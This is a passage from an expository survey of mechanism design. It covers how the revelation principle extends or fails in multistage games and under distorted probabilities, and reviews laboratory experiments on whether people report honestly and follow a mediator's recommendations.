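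With rival principals, the reply is correct but much less helpful. The universal type space contains every report an agent might need to make, but nobody can search it for the best offer the way one can search the eight numbers of a trading plan. Extended types are easier to describe, but they include signals that each principal can design in endless ways. Such theorems are still useful for testing whether an equilibrium would survive if a principal tried something more elaborate, but they are a poor guide to what a particular firm should offer.

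Richer reports take even more effort to prepare. If a bidder cannot list a billion values, also requiring a report of how hard the list was to compile does not help. One can restrict the theory to mechanisms that people can feasibly use, but this may exclude the direct mechanism.

The reply can also reintroduce the missing commitment. The noisy device gives the employer 28.7 only if somebody will receive the worker's report, garble it as agreed and keep the original secret. An outside consultant with a reputation for discretion might do this. If the consultant would tell the employer everything, the worker is in effect reporting directly to the employer, who should expect no more than 27.5 from a single report.

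## Games played over several stages

The consultant in that example passes on a single report. A consultant who stayed with the firm for years would hear from the worker many times and base each piece of advice on what had happened since the last. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, describe such *multistage games*. Each stage starts with a move of nature, after which the players learn something about past moves and choose their actions at the same time. The one-stage proof of the revelation principle does not cover these games, because it assumes that all reports come before all actions.

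### Advice one stage at a time

At each stage of a direct mechanism for a multistage game, every player reports their last action and whatever they have just learned, and the mediator then recommends their next action.

The mediator often has to withhold advice about later stages. Suppose a contractor must pay 1 to prepare for a job that has a one-half chance of going ahead and brings in 4 if it does. The mediator knows whether the job will go ahead but wants the contractor to prepare in either case. If the mediator does not reveal this until the contractor has prepared, preparing has an expected profit of $\tfrac12\times4-1=1$, so the contractor prepares. If the mediator reveals the whole plan at the start, a contractor who learns that the job will not go ahead will not prepare.

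Makris and Renou (2018), in *Information design in multi-stage games*, show that a designer who controls only information needs a mediator that can make recommendations at every point in the game, because recommending complete strategies at the start is not enough. One of their examples is a central bank that holds weekly auctions of short-term funds and must decide how much to reveal about each auction before the next. Their result requires the mediator's signals to depend only on what has already happened, so the signals cannot carry information about a coin toss that has not yet happened.

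In 1986 Forges showed in *An Approach to Communication Equilibrium* that direct mechanisms are still sufficient if the players only have to be in Nash equilibrium. The proof extends the single-stage one by having the mediator carry out the players' old strategies on their behalf at every stage.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

This proof works because Nash equilibrium compares whole strategies from the start of the game. An event that never happens when everyone follows the plan adds nothing to expected payoffs, so the plan can have players act against their own interests if that event occurs.

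Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021), in *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*, give a three-period example with abstract payoffs, which a story about a delivery driver fits:

1. The driver goes to site A, site B or a quarry.
2. The driver alone learns whether the quarry was in use that day, which has even odds. The mediator sends an inspector to A or B.
3. The mediator and a guard see whether the driver and the inspector met. The guard then decides whether to fine the driver.

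The driver gains 1 by missing the inspector, loses 1 if fined, and loses 3 by going to the quarry. The guard loses 1 by imposing an unjustified fine and nothing by imposing a justified one. A fine is justified only if the driver went to the quarry while it was in use.

The mediator wants the driver and the inspector to meet at a site chosen by a coin toss. It tells both to go there and recommends that the guard impose a fine only if they fail to meet. The driver gets 0 by obeying, 0 by going to the other site (a gain of 1 cancelled by the fine), and −3 by going to the quarry. The driver is therefore willing to obey, and the guard never has to fine anyone, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

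But the driver obeys only because of the fine, and the guard may not be willing to impose it. After a missed meeting, she does better by doing nothing unless she is certain that the driver was in the quarry while it was in use.

Some of the protocols for talking without a mediator used *sequential equilibrium* to rule out threats that players would not want to carry out. This concept, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, also limits what players may believe after an unexpected event. Suppose that everyone, including the mediator, makes independent mistakes with small probabilities. Every move then has a positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a belief at every point. The allowed beliefs are the limits of these beliefs as the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero.

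Extra messages can therefore matter. A message that the mediator sends only by mistake does not affect what happens under the plan, but it gives players another possible explanation for an unexpected event.

### Myerson's codominated actions

*Multistage Games with Communication* (Myerson, 1986) gives a simple test for which plans remain equilibria when players must be rational even after unexpected events. The test is whether the plan avoids *codominated* actions. An action is codominated if no belief could justify it, given what the player knows and assuming others will avoid codominated actions later.

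Going to the quarry is codominated, because either site is better whatever the others do. Fining the driver is codominated after a meeting with the inspector, because the driver cannot have been in the quarry. Fining the driver is not codominated after a missed meeting, because the guard could believe that the driver was in the quarry while it was in use. The quarry therefore makes the threat of a fine possible, even though the driver would never go there. Without the quarry, no belief could justify a fine, and the driver could choose a site at random and miss the inspector half the time without being punished.

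In Myerson's *sequential communication equilibrium*, no player ever expects to gain by lying or disobeying, even after events that had probability zero. Beliefs come from a *conditional probability system*, which gives probabilities conditional on every possible event and keeps them consistent:

$$\mu(A\mid C)=\mu(A\mid B)\,\mu(B\mid C)\quad\text{whenever } A\subseteq B\subseteq C .$$

Myerson proved that a communication equilibrium is sequential in this sense if and only if it never uses codominated actions, a condition the driver's plan meets. To find every outcome that meets it, one works backwards from the last stage, deletes the codominated actions, and solves the usual linear inequalities for the remaining game.

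Myerson's rules for beliefs are looser than Kreps and Wilson's. They allow the guard to believe that the mediator recommends fines by mistake exactly when the driver has been in the quarry, even though the mediator cannot see where the driver went. In a sequential equilibrium, mistakes are independent, so the mediator can respond to a trip to the quarry only if the driver reports it.

### Getting the driver to confess

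With direct messages, the driver has no reason to give a useful report of the trip. The mediator can only tell the driver to go to A or B, because an obedient driver would have to follow an instruction to go to the quarry even if the mediator sent it by mistake. Suppose the driver is told to go to A or B but goes to the quarry by mistake. A fine would cost the driver 1 whether or not the quarry was in use, so in both cases the driver makes whichever report is least likely to lead to one. A fine is then equally likely in the two cases. A guard told to impose one can be at most 50 per cent sure that it is justified, so she refuses and the threat fails.

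Sugaya and Wolitzky solve the problem with an extra message, a "free pass", which promises the driver that the mediator will almost certainly ignore later reports. The mediator sends it only by mistake. Let $k$ be a large number, and suppose that mistakes have these probabilities:

- The mediator sends a free pass instead of an instruction with probability $1/k$.
- A driver with a pass goes to the quarry with probability $1/k$, and otherwise chooses A or B at random.
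- If a driver with a pass reports having been in the quarry while it was in use, the mediator breaks its promise and recommends a fine with probability $1/k$.
- A driver without a pass goes to each of the two wrong places with probability only $1/k^4$.

A driver with a pass can report honestly, because the risk that confessing leads to a fine disappears as $k$ grows. A driver without a pass gains nothing by lying, since a missed meeting leads to a fine whatever the driver reports.

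Suppose the guard hears "fine" after a missed meeting. The chance that this follows a free pass is $1/(2k^3)$, where the 2 reflects the even odds that the quarry was in use. The chance that it follows ordinary disobedience is about $2/k^4$, which is much smaller when $k$ is large. The guard is therefore 80 per cent sure the fine is justified if $k$ is 10, 97 per cent sure if $k$ is 100, and 99.7 per cent sure if $k$ is 1,000. In the limit she is certain, so she is willing to impose the fine and the driver obeys.

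Sequential equilibrium allows this belief, but the belief is not very plausible. The guard has to explain the missed meeting by three separate mistakes, when one act of disobedience would explain it just as well. The example shows more about how the equilibrium concept works than about how to deter real drivers.

### Feasible outcomes and necessary messages

The revelation principle combines two claims, which Sugaya and Wolitzky name separately in an earlier draft (2019) of *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games*. The *implementation* principle concerns which outcomes are feasible, and the *communication* principle is that honest reports and obeyed recommendations are enough to reach them. In one-stage games, the same proof establishes both. In multistage games, the implementation principle holds for sequential equilibrium but the communication principle does not.

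| Equilibrium concept | Feasible outcomes | Messages needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | All outcomes of honest and obedient Nash equilibria | Direct |
| Sugaya and Wolitzky's perfect Bayesian equilibrium | The same, but only if the plan avoids codominated actions | Direct |
| Sequential, if the mediator can make mistakes | Exactly those in the row above | Direct, plus one extra message |
| Sequential, if the mediator never makes mistakes | Sometimes fewer | Sometimes more than direct |

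*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* refers to several concepts that usually restrict beliefs less than sequential equilibrium does. Sugaya and Wolitzky's version, like Myerson's concept, uses a conditional probability system. Any concept stricter than theirs but looser than sequential equilibrium has the same feasible outcomes.

In the driver's game, the mediator could use "go to the quarry" as its free pass, since that instruction has no other use. Sugaya and Wolitzky extend the game so that the mediator sometimes needs to mean this instruction literally, and the free pass then needs a separate message. One extra message for each player at each stage is always enough. In 1988 Townsend had proposed a different addition, letting players report their whole history at every stage so that they can confess to earlier lies, but this does not make any further outcomes feasible.

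Although the communication principle fails, researchers can still use Myerson's method to find what a mediator could achieve. The failure does matter to someone who has to write the messages. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their results for finite games with a fixed number of stages, whereas much of the research on dynamic mechanisms assumes a continuum of types. They conjecture that their result for perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends to that case.

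### When direct messages are enough

Direct messages are enough for sequential equilibrium in several classes of games. One is games with a single agent, where the mediator has no other player's beliefs to influence. Another is games with hidden information but no hidden action, which include most models of dynamic mechanism design. Players in these games only report, so the plan does not depend on their willingness to punish one another. A third is games in which no player can ever be sure that another has deviated, because everything they see could have happened under the plan. In all these games, any Nash equilibrium outcome is also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

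In games with hidden action but no payoff-relevant private information, direct messages are enough if payoffs add up stage by stage and what players observe does not affect later payoffs, as in a finitely repeated game where everyone knows the payoffs. Under these conditions, a player's private history does not affect whether a belief can justify an action, so the mediator doesn't need to ask about it. But some Nash equilibrium outcomes are still lost because they rely on empty threats.

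Direct messages are enough for some route-advice problems but not for others. In 2014 Ilan Kremer, Yishay Mansour and Michael Perry studied a planner who persuades some commuters to try an unfamiliar road so that later ones can learn from them. Each commuter travels once, and nobody's journey affects anyone else's. Direct messages are enough here because how one commuter would react to a surprise gives no other commuter a reason to obey or disobey the planner.

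Suppose instead that commuters travel every day and slow one another down. Whether some of them follow the advice can then depend on how others would respond to an unexpected traffic jam, and the planner may need to learn which road each commuter secretly took. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that direct messages may no longer be enough. A navigation company could still use Myerson's method to work out which traffic patterns are achievable, but it might need something like a free pass to achieve them.

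### Mediators who never make mistakes

The free pass works only because the guard can believe that the mediator has made mistakes. In *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication*, Gerardi and Myerson study mediators who never make mistakes. A player who receives an unexpected message must then conclude that another player has deviated. This rules out some outcomes that pass Myerson's 1986 test, and direct messages are not always enough to achieve the rest.

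This stricter model may suit a mediator that is a well-tested computer program, while the looser one suits a human adviser. The choice between them hardly matters when there is hidden information but no hidden action. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, a mediator who never errs can in that case at least come arbitrarily close to any Nash equilibrium outcome.

Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens had found in 1996 that direct recommendations are also not always enough for *perfect correlated equilibrium*, which describes what players can achieve with a mediator if they must be in *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' strategies are the limit of equilibria in which everyone is forced to take every action with some small probability.

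### Secret permission to shirk

Advice given over several stages can achieve outcomes that a single round cannot. *Dynamic mediation and moral hazard* (Vong, 2025) studies a worker who serves a new client in every period. The client accepts or rejects the worker, and if accepted, the worker either works or shirks. Everyone sees whether the output is good, but only the worker knows how hard they worked. The firm that employs the worker cannot vary the pay and can only send private messages, following a rule it commits to at the start.

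Suppose the worker gets 4 from a period of effort, 6 from shirking and 0 if the client rejects them. A client gains 1 on average from effort and loses 1 from shirking. Output is good 80 per cent of the time with effort and 40 per cent without it.

In a single period, an accepted worker would shirk whatever the firm said, so the client would reject the worker. Repetition helps because later clients can reject a worker whose output has been bad. But even a diligent worker has bad output a fifth of the time, so clients sometimes reject a worker who was only unlucky. By Vong's formula, these rejections reduce the worker's payoff by 1 per period, to an average of at most 3.

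Without a mediator, occasional shirking would not raise this figure. The client must expect effort at least half the time, so the worker would have to choose between effort and shirking at random. A worker will do that only if both give the same expected payoff, so shirking gains the worker nothing.

A firm can use a secret lottery instead. In some periods it asks for effort, and in others it tells the worker to shirk, without telling the client which kind of period it is. The client accepts as long as effort is at least as likely as shirking. The worker now strictly gains from the periods of shirking, and bad output in those periods carries no penalty. The worker's highest possible average payoff rises to

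$$\tfrac12\times3+\tfrac12\times6=4.5 .$$

The prospect of more such periods also makes effort more attractive. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Without a mediator, the worker can be motivated to make an effort only if $\delta$ is at least 0.63, whereas 0.53 is enough with a mediator.

The best plan changes over time. The firm tracks the future payoff it has promised the worker. In periods of effort, this promise rises after good output and falls after bad output. Secret lotteries take place only while the promise is high, as it is at the start. At intermediate levels the firm always asks for effort, and at low levels it also has some clients reject the worker. Every worker eventually has enough bad luck to end the lotteries permanently. From then on, the firm would do equally well by announcing its instructions publicly.

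The difficulty with unexpected events hardly arises here. Both effort and shirking can lead to good or bad output, so nobody can be sure that the worker has disobeyed. A client who disobeys is easy to spot, but she deals with the worker only once and does not care what happens later.

Compared with having no mediator, the plan benefits both the worker and the average client only if the worker is patient enough. A less patient worker needs more rejections and more periods of shirking as incentives, and both hurt clients. However patient the worker is, the result falls short of the first best by a fixed amount, because the firm still needs some rejections to motivate effort.

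Vong notes that firms give newcomers the most individual attention and often let high performers cut corners, as the model predicts. These practices are weak evidence for the model, since newcomers also need more training and managers may be reluctant to lose their best staff. The lottery would be hard to keep secret in many workplaces, and a client who learned that the worker had been told to shirk would refuse the service.

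## Whether people report honestly and follow recommendations

The best plan in Vong's model can leave the client with nothing to gain by accepting the worker. Optimal plans often leave someone indifferent, because giving people a stronger reason to comply usually means giving up something else. Laboratory experiments show what people do when they are indifferent.

### A mediator without power

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, asked 144 subjects, mostly students, to divide 100 points in pairs. Each subject was either strong or weak, and only that subject knew which. If a pair failed to agree, the total shrank to 70. A strong subject paired with a weak one then got all 70 points, while two subjects of equal strength split them.

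In some rounds the two subjects sent each other messages about their strength and then each demanded a share. In others they reported privately to a computer, which either recommended a division or refused to mediate. Either subject could reject the recommendation. Each subject played 20 rounds of both kinds, with random partners. Half the sessions began with the direct-message rounds and half with the computer rounds.

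In half the sessions, subjects were strong half the time. The computer then followed this program, which everyone could see on a screen:

| Reports | Computer's response |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | 70 to the strong and 30 to the weak (probability 5/8), or 50 each (3/8) |
| Both strong | 50 each (1/2), or refuses to mediate (1/2) |

If everyone is honest and accepts, 87.5 per cent of pairs divide the points peacefully. The refusals deter weak players from claiming to be strong. Because mixed reports occasionally lead to an equal split, a strong player who is offered 50 cannot tell whether the other is weak.

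Under the program, a weak player is indifferent between honesty and lying, expecting 43.75 from either. A strong player who is offered 50 infers that the other is strong with probability 4/7, so fighting is worth $\tfrac47\times35+\tfrac37\times70=50$, the same as accepting.

In the other sessions, subjects were strong a third of the time, and the computer used a different program. The table shows the results for both versions. For direct talk, the prediction is the most peaceful equilibrium that Casella and colleagues work out for the game as played.

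| | Strong half the time: direct talk | Strong half the time: mediator | Strong a third of the time: direct talk | Strong a third of the time: mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak subjects who admit it | 31% | 57% | 30% | 64% |
| Peace, predicted | 59% | 87.5% | 44% | 78% |
| Peace, observed | 57% | 55% | 49% | 46% |

Weak subjects were about twice as likely to admit weakness to the computer mediator as to their opponent. But peace was no more frequent with the mediator than without it, and the mediated rate was about 32 percentage points below the prediction in both versions.

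Casella and colleagues attribute this partly to the program's other, less peaceful equilibria. They also show that the best equilibrium is fragile. If weak players lie one time in ten, a strong player who is offered 50 expects 50.28 from fighting, even if all other strong players would accept. In theory, every strong player should then reject 50, so a few lies cause a sudden drop in peace. In the experiment, strong subjects who had reported honestly rejected 36 per cent of these offers. That was fewer than self-interest would predict once others were lying, but still too many to keep the peace.

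When subjects were strong only a third of the time, the problem was a double deviation, in which strong subjects claimed to be weak about three times in ten and then usually rejected what the computer offered them. This did not lower their payoff, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak opponent and 35 from a strong one whether they are honest and obedient or lie and then fight. Casella and colleagues suggest that some subjects may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to start a conflict.

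Most mistakes cost subjects little. In both versions, more than 90 per cent of subjects lost less than 5 per cent of their best available payoff in the strong role, as did 64 per cent in the weak role. This makes the experiment a severe test of the theory, because the program gave subjects almost no incentive to behave as predicted.

A program that gives players a stronger incentive to report honestly and comply might do better. Suppose players are strong half the time. When only one player claims to be strong, the computer always recommends 70 for that player and 30 for the other, and when both do, it always refuses to recommend a split. A weak player would then expect 40 from honesty and 35 from lying. The predicted rate of peace would fall to 75 per cent, but a few lies would no longer give strong players a reason to reject their offers. Casella and colleagues recommend testing programs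 that give people a strict incentive to comply.

When a third subject replaced the computer as mediator, with no announced program, the rate of peace fell to 50 per cent in the first version and 40 per cent in the second. In the first version, when both sides claimed to be strong, human mediators refused to mediate only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the computer. This made it safer for weak subjects to lie, and fewer of them were honest.

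### Advice in games of Chicken

Experiments that test only whether people follow recommendations have mostly used Chicken, which has the same structure as the game in which private advice gave each player 3.33. Each player chooses to be bold or cautious, and both do worst if both are bold.

*Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) reports an experiment with a two-player game. Two cautious players got 39 each, and two bold players got 3 each. If only one was bold, that player got 48 and the other got 9. Three quarters of the time, the plan recommended that exactly one player be bold, and otherwise it recommended that both be cautious. Subjects followed about 80 per cent of the recommendations in the main treatment. They earned more than they would have in the mixed equilibrium without advice, where players randomise independently, but less than they would have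 if everyone had followed the plan.

A player told to be cautious is again indifferent, expecting 21 from either obeying or being bold if the other player obeys. If the other player disobeys a fifth of the time after either recommendation, the first expects 22.2 from obeying and 22.8 from being bold, so doubt about whether the other will obey is enough to justify disobeying.

Cason and Sharma tested this explanation by pairing subjects with robots that always followed recommendations. Subjects then obeyed, even when another person received the robot's earnings. Uncertainty about what the other person would do can therefore explain the disobedience, but concern about the other person's payoff does not.

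Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, asked whether people would follow any advice that was in their interest, or only advice that led to good results. Their 192 subjects played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Two cautious players got 7 each and two bold players got nothing. If only one was bold, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Each subject saw one of four plans:

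- The "good" plan chose with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one player was cautious.
- The "Nash" plan made one player bold and the other cautious, with equal chances of each role.
- The "bad" plan did this 80 per cent of the time and told both to be bold otherwise.
- The "very good" plan told both to be cautious 80 per cent of the time and otherwise made one of them bold.

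The first three plans are correlated equilibria. The "very good" plan is not, because a player told to be cautious would gain by being bold.

| Plan | Payoff if everyone obeys | Recommendations followed | Expected if players ignored the advice | Average payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

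The fourth column assumes that players follow the mixed equilibrium, in which their actions match some recommendations by chance. Without advice, subjects earned an average of 5.39.

Subjects were not simply obeying to please the experimenter, since they would then have followed the "very good" plan too. They also largely ignored the "bad" plan, although following it was each player's best choice if the other player followed it. Because so many others disobeyed, following it brought almost no advantage in practice, and subjects could reasonably expect little from it.

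Even the "good" plan hardly raised payoffs, and the differences between the four plans were not statistically significant. Advice can therefore clearly change behaviour without producing much of the promised gain.

Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared two plans under which players would earn an average of 14 each if they followed their recommendations. The 96 subjects played a version of Chicken in which two cautious players got 14 each, two bold players got 2 each, and a bold player facing a cautious one got 17 while the cautious one got 11. Under the public plan, each player's recommendation revealed the other's, because exactly one was always told to be bold. The private plan was like Duffy and Feltovich's "good" plan.

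| Recommendation | Public plan: cost of disobeying | Public plan: followed | Private plan: cost of disobeying | Private plan: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be bold | 3 | 69% | 3 | 65% |
| Be cautious | 9 | 88% | 3 | 75% |

The costs assume that the other player obeys. The plans differed significantly only in how often subjects obeyed the recommendation to be cautious, which was also where the costs differed. Over the 20 rounds, obedience rose under the public plan and fell under the private one.

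The figure of 75 per cent is weak evidence that the advice had an effect, because players in the mixed equilibrium would be cautious three quarters of the time without any advice. The private plan had a clearer effect on subjects told to be bold. They obeyed 65 per cent of the time, while the mixed equilibrium predicts that players would be bold only 25 per cent of the time.

### Unequal payoffs

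Random recommendations may give people equal chances but very unequal payoffs. In *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) had 288 subjects play six games in which two people each chose A or B. If they chose different actions, the one who chose A got the larger prize and the one who chose B got the smaller. If they chose the same action, both got nothing. A computer recommended A to one of them at random and B to the other.

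If both players care only about their own earnings and expect each other to obey, they should always follow the advice. Players told to choose A nearly always did, but the others often refused, as the table shows for the treatment in which everyone received advice. The last two columns are calculated from how often the favoured players obeyed.

| Larger and smaller prize | A recommendations followed | B recommendations followed | Average payoff from obeying B | Average payoff from disobeying B |
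|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 1 | 92% | 41% | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 10 and 1 | 87% | 47% | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| 7 and 1 | 91% | 58% | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| 10 and 4 | 94% | 67% | 3.78 | 0.56 |
| 13 and 7 | 87% | 79% | 6.09 | 1.69 |
| 10 and 7 | 92% | 84% | 6.42 | 0.83 |

Anbarcı and colleagues explain the refusals by a dislike of receiving less than the other person. Suppose each point by which a player trails the other feels like losing $\alpha$ points. A player offered the smaller prize $n$ while the other gets $M$ will obey only if $n-\alpha(M-n)\ge0$, or $\alpha\le n/(M-n)$. The upper limit on $\alpha$ is 1/12 for prizes of 13 and 1, but 7/6 for prizes of 13 and 7. Obedience should therefore rise with the smaller prize and fall as the gap widens, which matches the observed behavior.

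But in the two games with the least obedience, a selfish player would also have gained by disobeying, because the favoured player occasionally chose B and a small chance of 10 or 13 was worth more than a large chance of 1. Better evidence for a dislike of inequality comes from the game with prizes of 7 and 1, where 42 per cent of the less favoured subjects disobeyed even though this lowered their expected earnings. Having subjects play against robots that always chose A would separate the two explanations, as it did for Cason and Sharma.

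People can also misjudge which advice others will follow. In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) put subjects in the mediator's role, writing plans for robots that obeyed only when it was in their interest. Within five attempts, 79 per cent found the best fair plan for a game like the one with unequal prizes, but only 37 per cent did so for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Many kept recommending cooperation, which the robots never followed. In two versions of Chicken, over 90 per cent found a plan that the robots would follow, but at most 30 per cent found the best one.

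### Honest bids and obvious strategies

When a mechanism enforces the outcome, the only question is whether people report honestly. In a second-price auction, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, so doubts about other bidders should not matter. Yet John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found in 1987 that laboratory subjects often bid more than the object was worth to them. In ascending auctions, however, subjects soon learned to drop out close to their own value.

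Shengwu Li proposed an explanation in 2017. He called a strategy *obviously dominant* if its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any deviation, judged from the moment the two first differ. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if every player has such a strategy.

Suppose a bidder in an ascending auction values the object at 6. When the price reaches 4, leaving gives the bidder nothing, while staying until 6 cannot lead to a loss. Once the price passes 6, leaving still gives nothing, but staying can only lead to a loss. The bidder can therefore decide when to leave without considering what the others will do.

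In a sealed second-price auction, the worst result of bidding 6 is to win nothing, while the best result of bidding 8 is to win the object for almost nothing. The bidder can see that 6 is the better bid only by comparing the two bids separately for each possible rival bid. Bidding 8 changes the result only when the rival bids between 6 and 8, and in that case the bidder wins at a loss.

In Li's laboratory experiment, subjects played the dominant strategy more often when it was obvious. So asking everyone for their values at once, as in a second-price auction, can make it harder for them to see that honesty is their best strategy, even though an ascending auction counts as the same plan under the revelation principle. Casella and colleagues suggest looking for mediation programs that are strategically simple in a similar sense.

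### When people distort probabilities

Even people who calculate carefully may not maximise expected payoffs. In *cumulative prospect theory*, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1992, people value a gamble using decision weights that distort its probabilities. *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents* (Phade and Anantharam, 2021) shows that the usual revelation principle fails for such people.

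In one of their examples, a person treats probabilities of 25, 50 and 75 per cent as if they were about 0.31, 0.43 and 0.58. The old mechanism lets this person choose from three options:

- Option a gives 4.60 or nothing, with equal chances.
- Option b gives 3.30 or 1, with equal chances.
- Option c gives 1.99 for certain.

The person values both a and b at 2, so is willing to toss a coin between them, and never chooses c. Another type of person always chooses c.

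An honest direct mechanism would ask for the person's type and toss the coin for them. When reporting, the person would then face a single gamble with four equally likely results: 4.60, 3.30, 1 and 0. Its value is found by adding each step up from the worst result, multiplied by the weight on reaching at least that step:

$$0.585\times1+0.435\times2.30+0.308\times1.30\approx1.985 .$$

This is less than 1.99, so the person would claim to be the other type to get option c.

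In the usual proof of the revelation principle, the mediator randomises on people's behalf. This makes no difference under expected utility, because someone who values two gambles equally values any mixture of them the same. But people who distort probabilities can value the mixture less than either gamble.

Phade and Anantharam restore the revelation principle by having the mediator send messages before it asks for reports. In this example, the mediator tosses the coin and announces whether an honest report will lead to a or b. The person then compares an option worth 2 with one worth 1.99, and reports honestly.

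With several players, the mediator may have to send messages privately. In another example, player 1 expects 34 from lying. Honesty also gives player 1 34 if the mediator reveals the result of the draw, but less otherwise. Player 2 expects −33 from lying, −33.48 from honesty if told the result, and −32.94 from honesty if not told. The mediator must therefore tell player 1 the result without telling player 2.

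Under the repaired principle, private messages followed by honest reports can reproduce any Bayes-Nash equilibrium outcome of a mechanism that enforces its decisions. The designer has to choose the messages, which enlarges the search, and the theorem does not cover actions that players control themselves. Under the unrepaired plan, the person in the first example loses only about 0.005 by being honest, far less than many laboratory subjects gave up without seeming to mind.

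### Honesty or obedience

Failure to follow recommendations probably does more damage than dishonest reporting, though the raw rates in the mediation experiment hardly show it. When subjects were strong half the time, 57 per cent of the weak ones admitted being weak, and honest strong subjects accepted 64 per cent of the offers of 50. Peaceful division was reached by 55 per cent of pairs. If subjects had reported as they did but accepted every recommendation, about 80 per cent would have reached one. If all had reported honestly but accepted recommendations at the observed rates, about 70 per cent would have.

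The two failures are linked, however, because lies gave strong subjects a good reason to reject offers, and being able to reject offers meant that some lies did not lower the liar's expected payoff. A strong player expects 52.5 whether they report honestly and obey or claim to be weak and then fight. If the computer could enforce its decisions, the same lie would bring only 43.75.

An experiment could therefore compare enforcement and advice by running the same program in two treatments, one with binding divisions and one in which subjects could refuse. Casella and colleagues adapted a 2015 model by Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, who proved that a mediator in this setting can achieve as much peace as an arbitrator who imposes the division, provided the arbitrator cannot force anyone into arbitration. The predicted rate of peace is therefore 87.5 per cent in both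 treatments. If binding divisions left reports unchanged, peace would rise from 55 to about 80 per cent, and any further rise would come from greater honesty. In a third treatment, subjects would receive advice and play against a robot they knew to be honest and obedient. This would show how much of the remaining disobedience comes from doubts about the other player.
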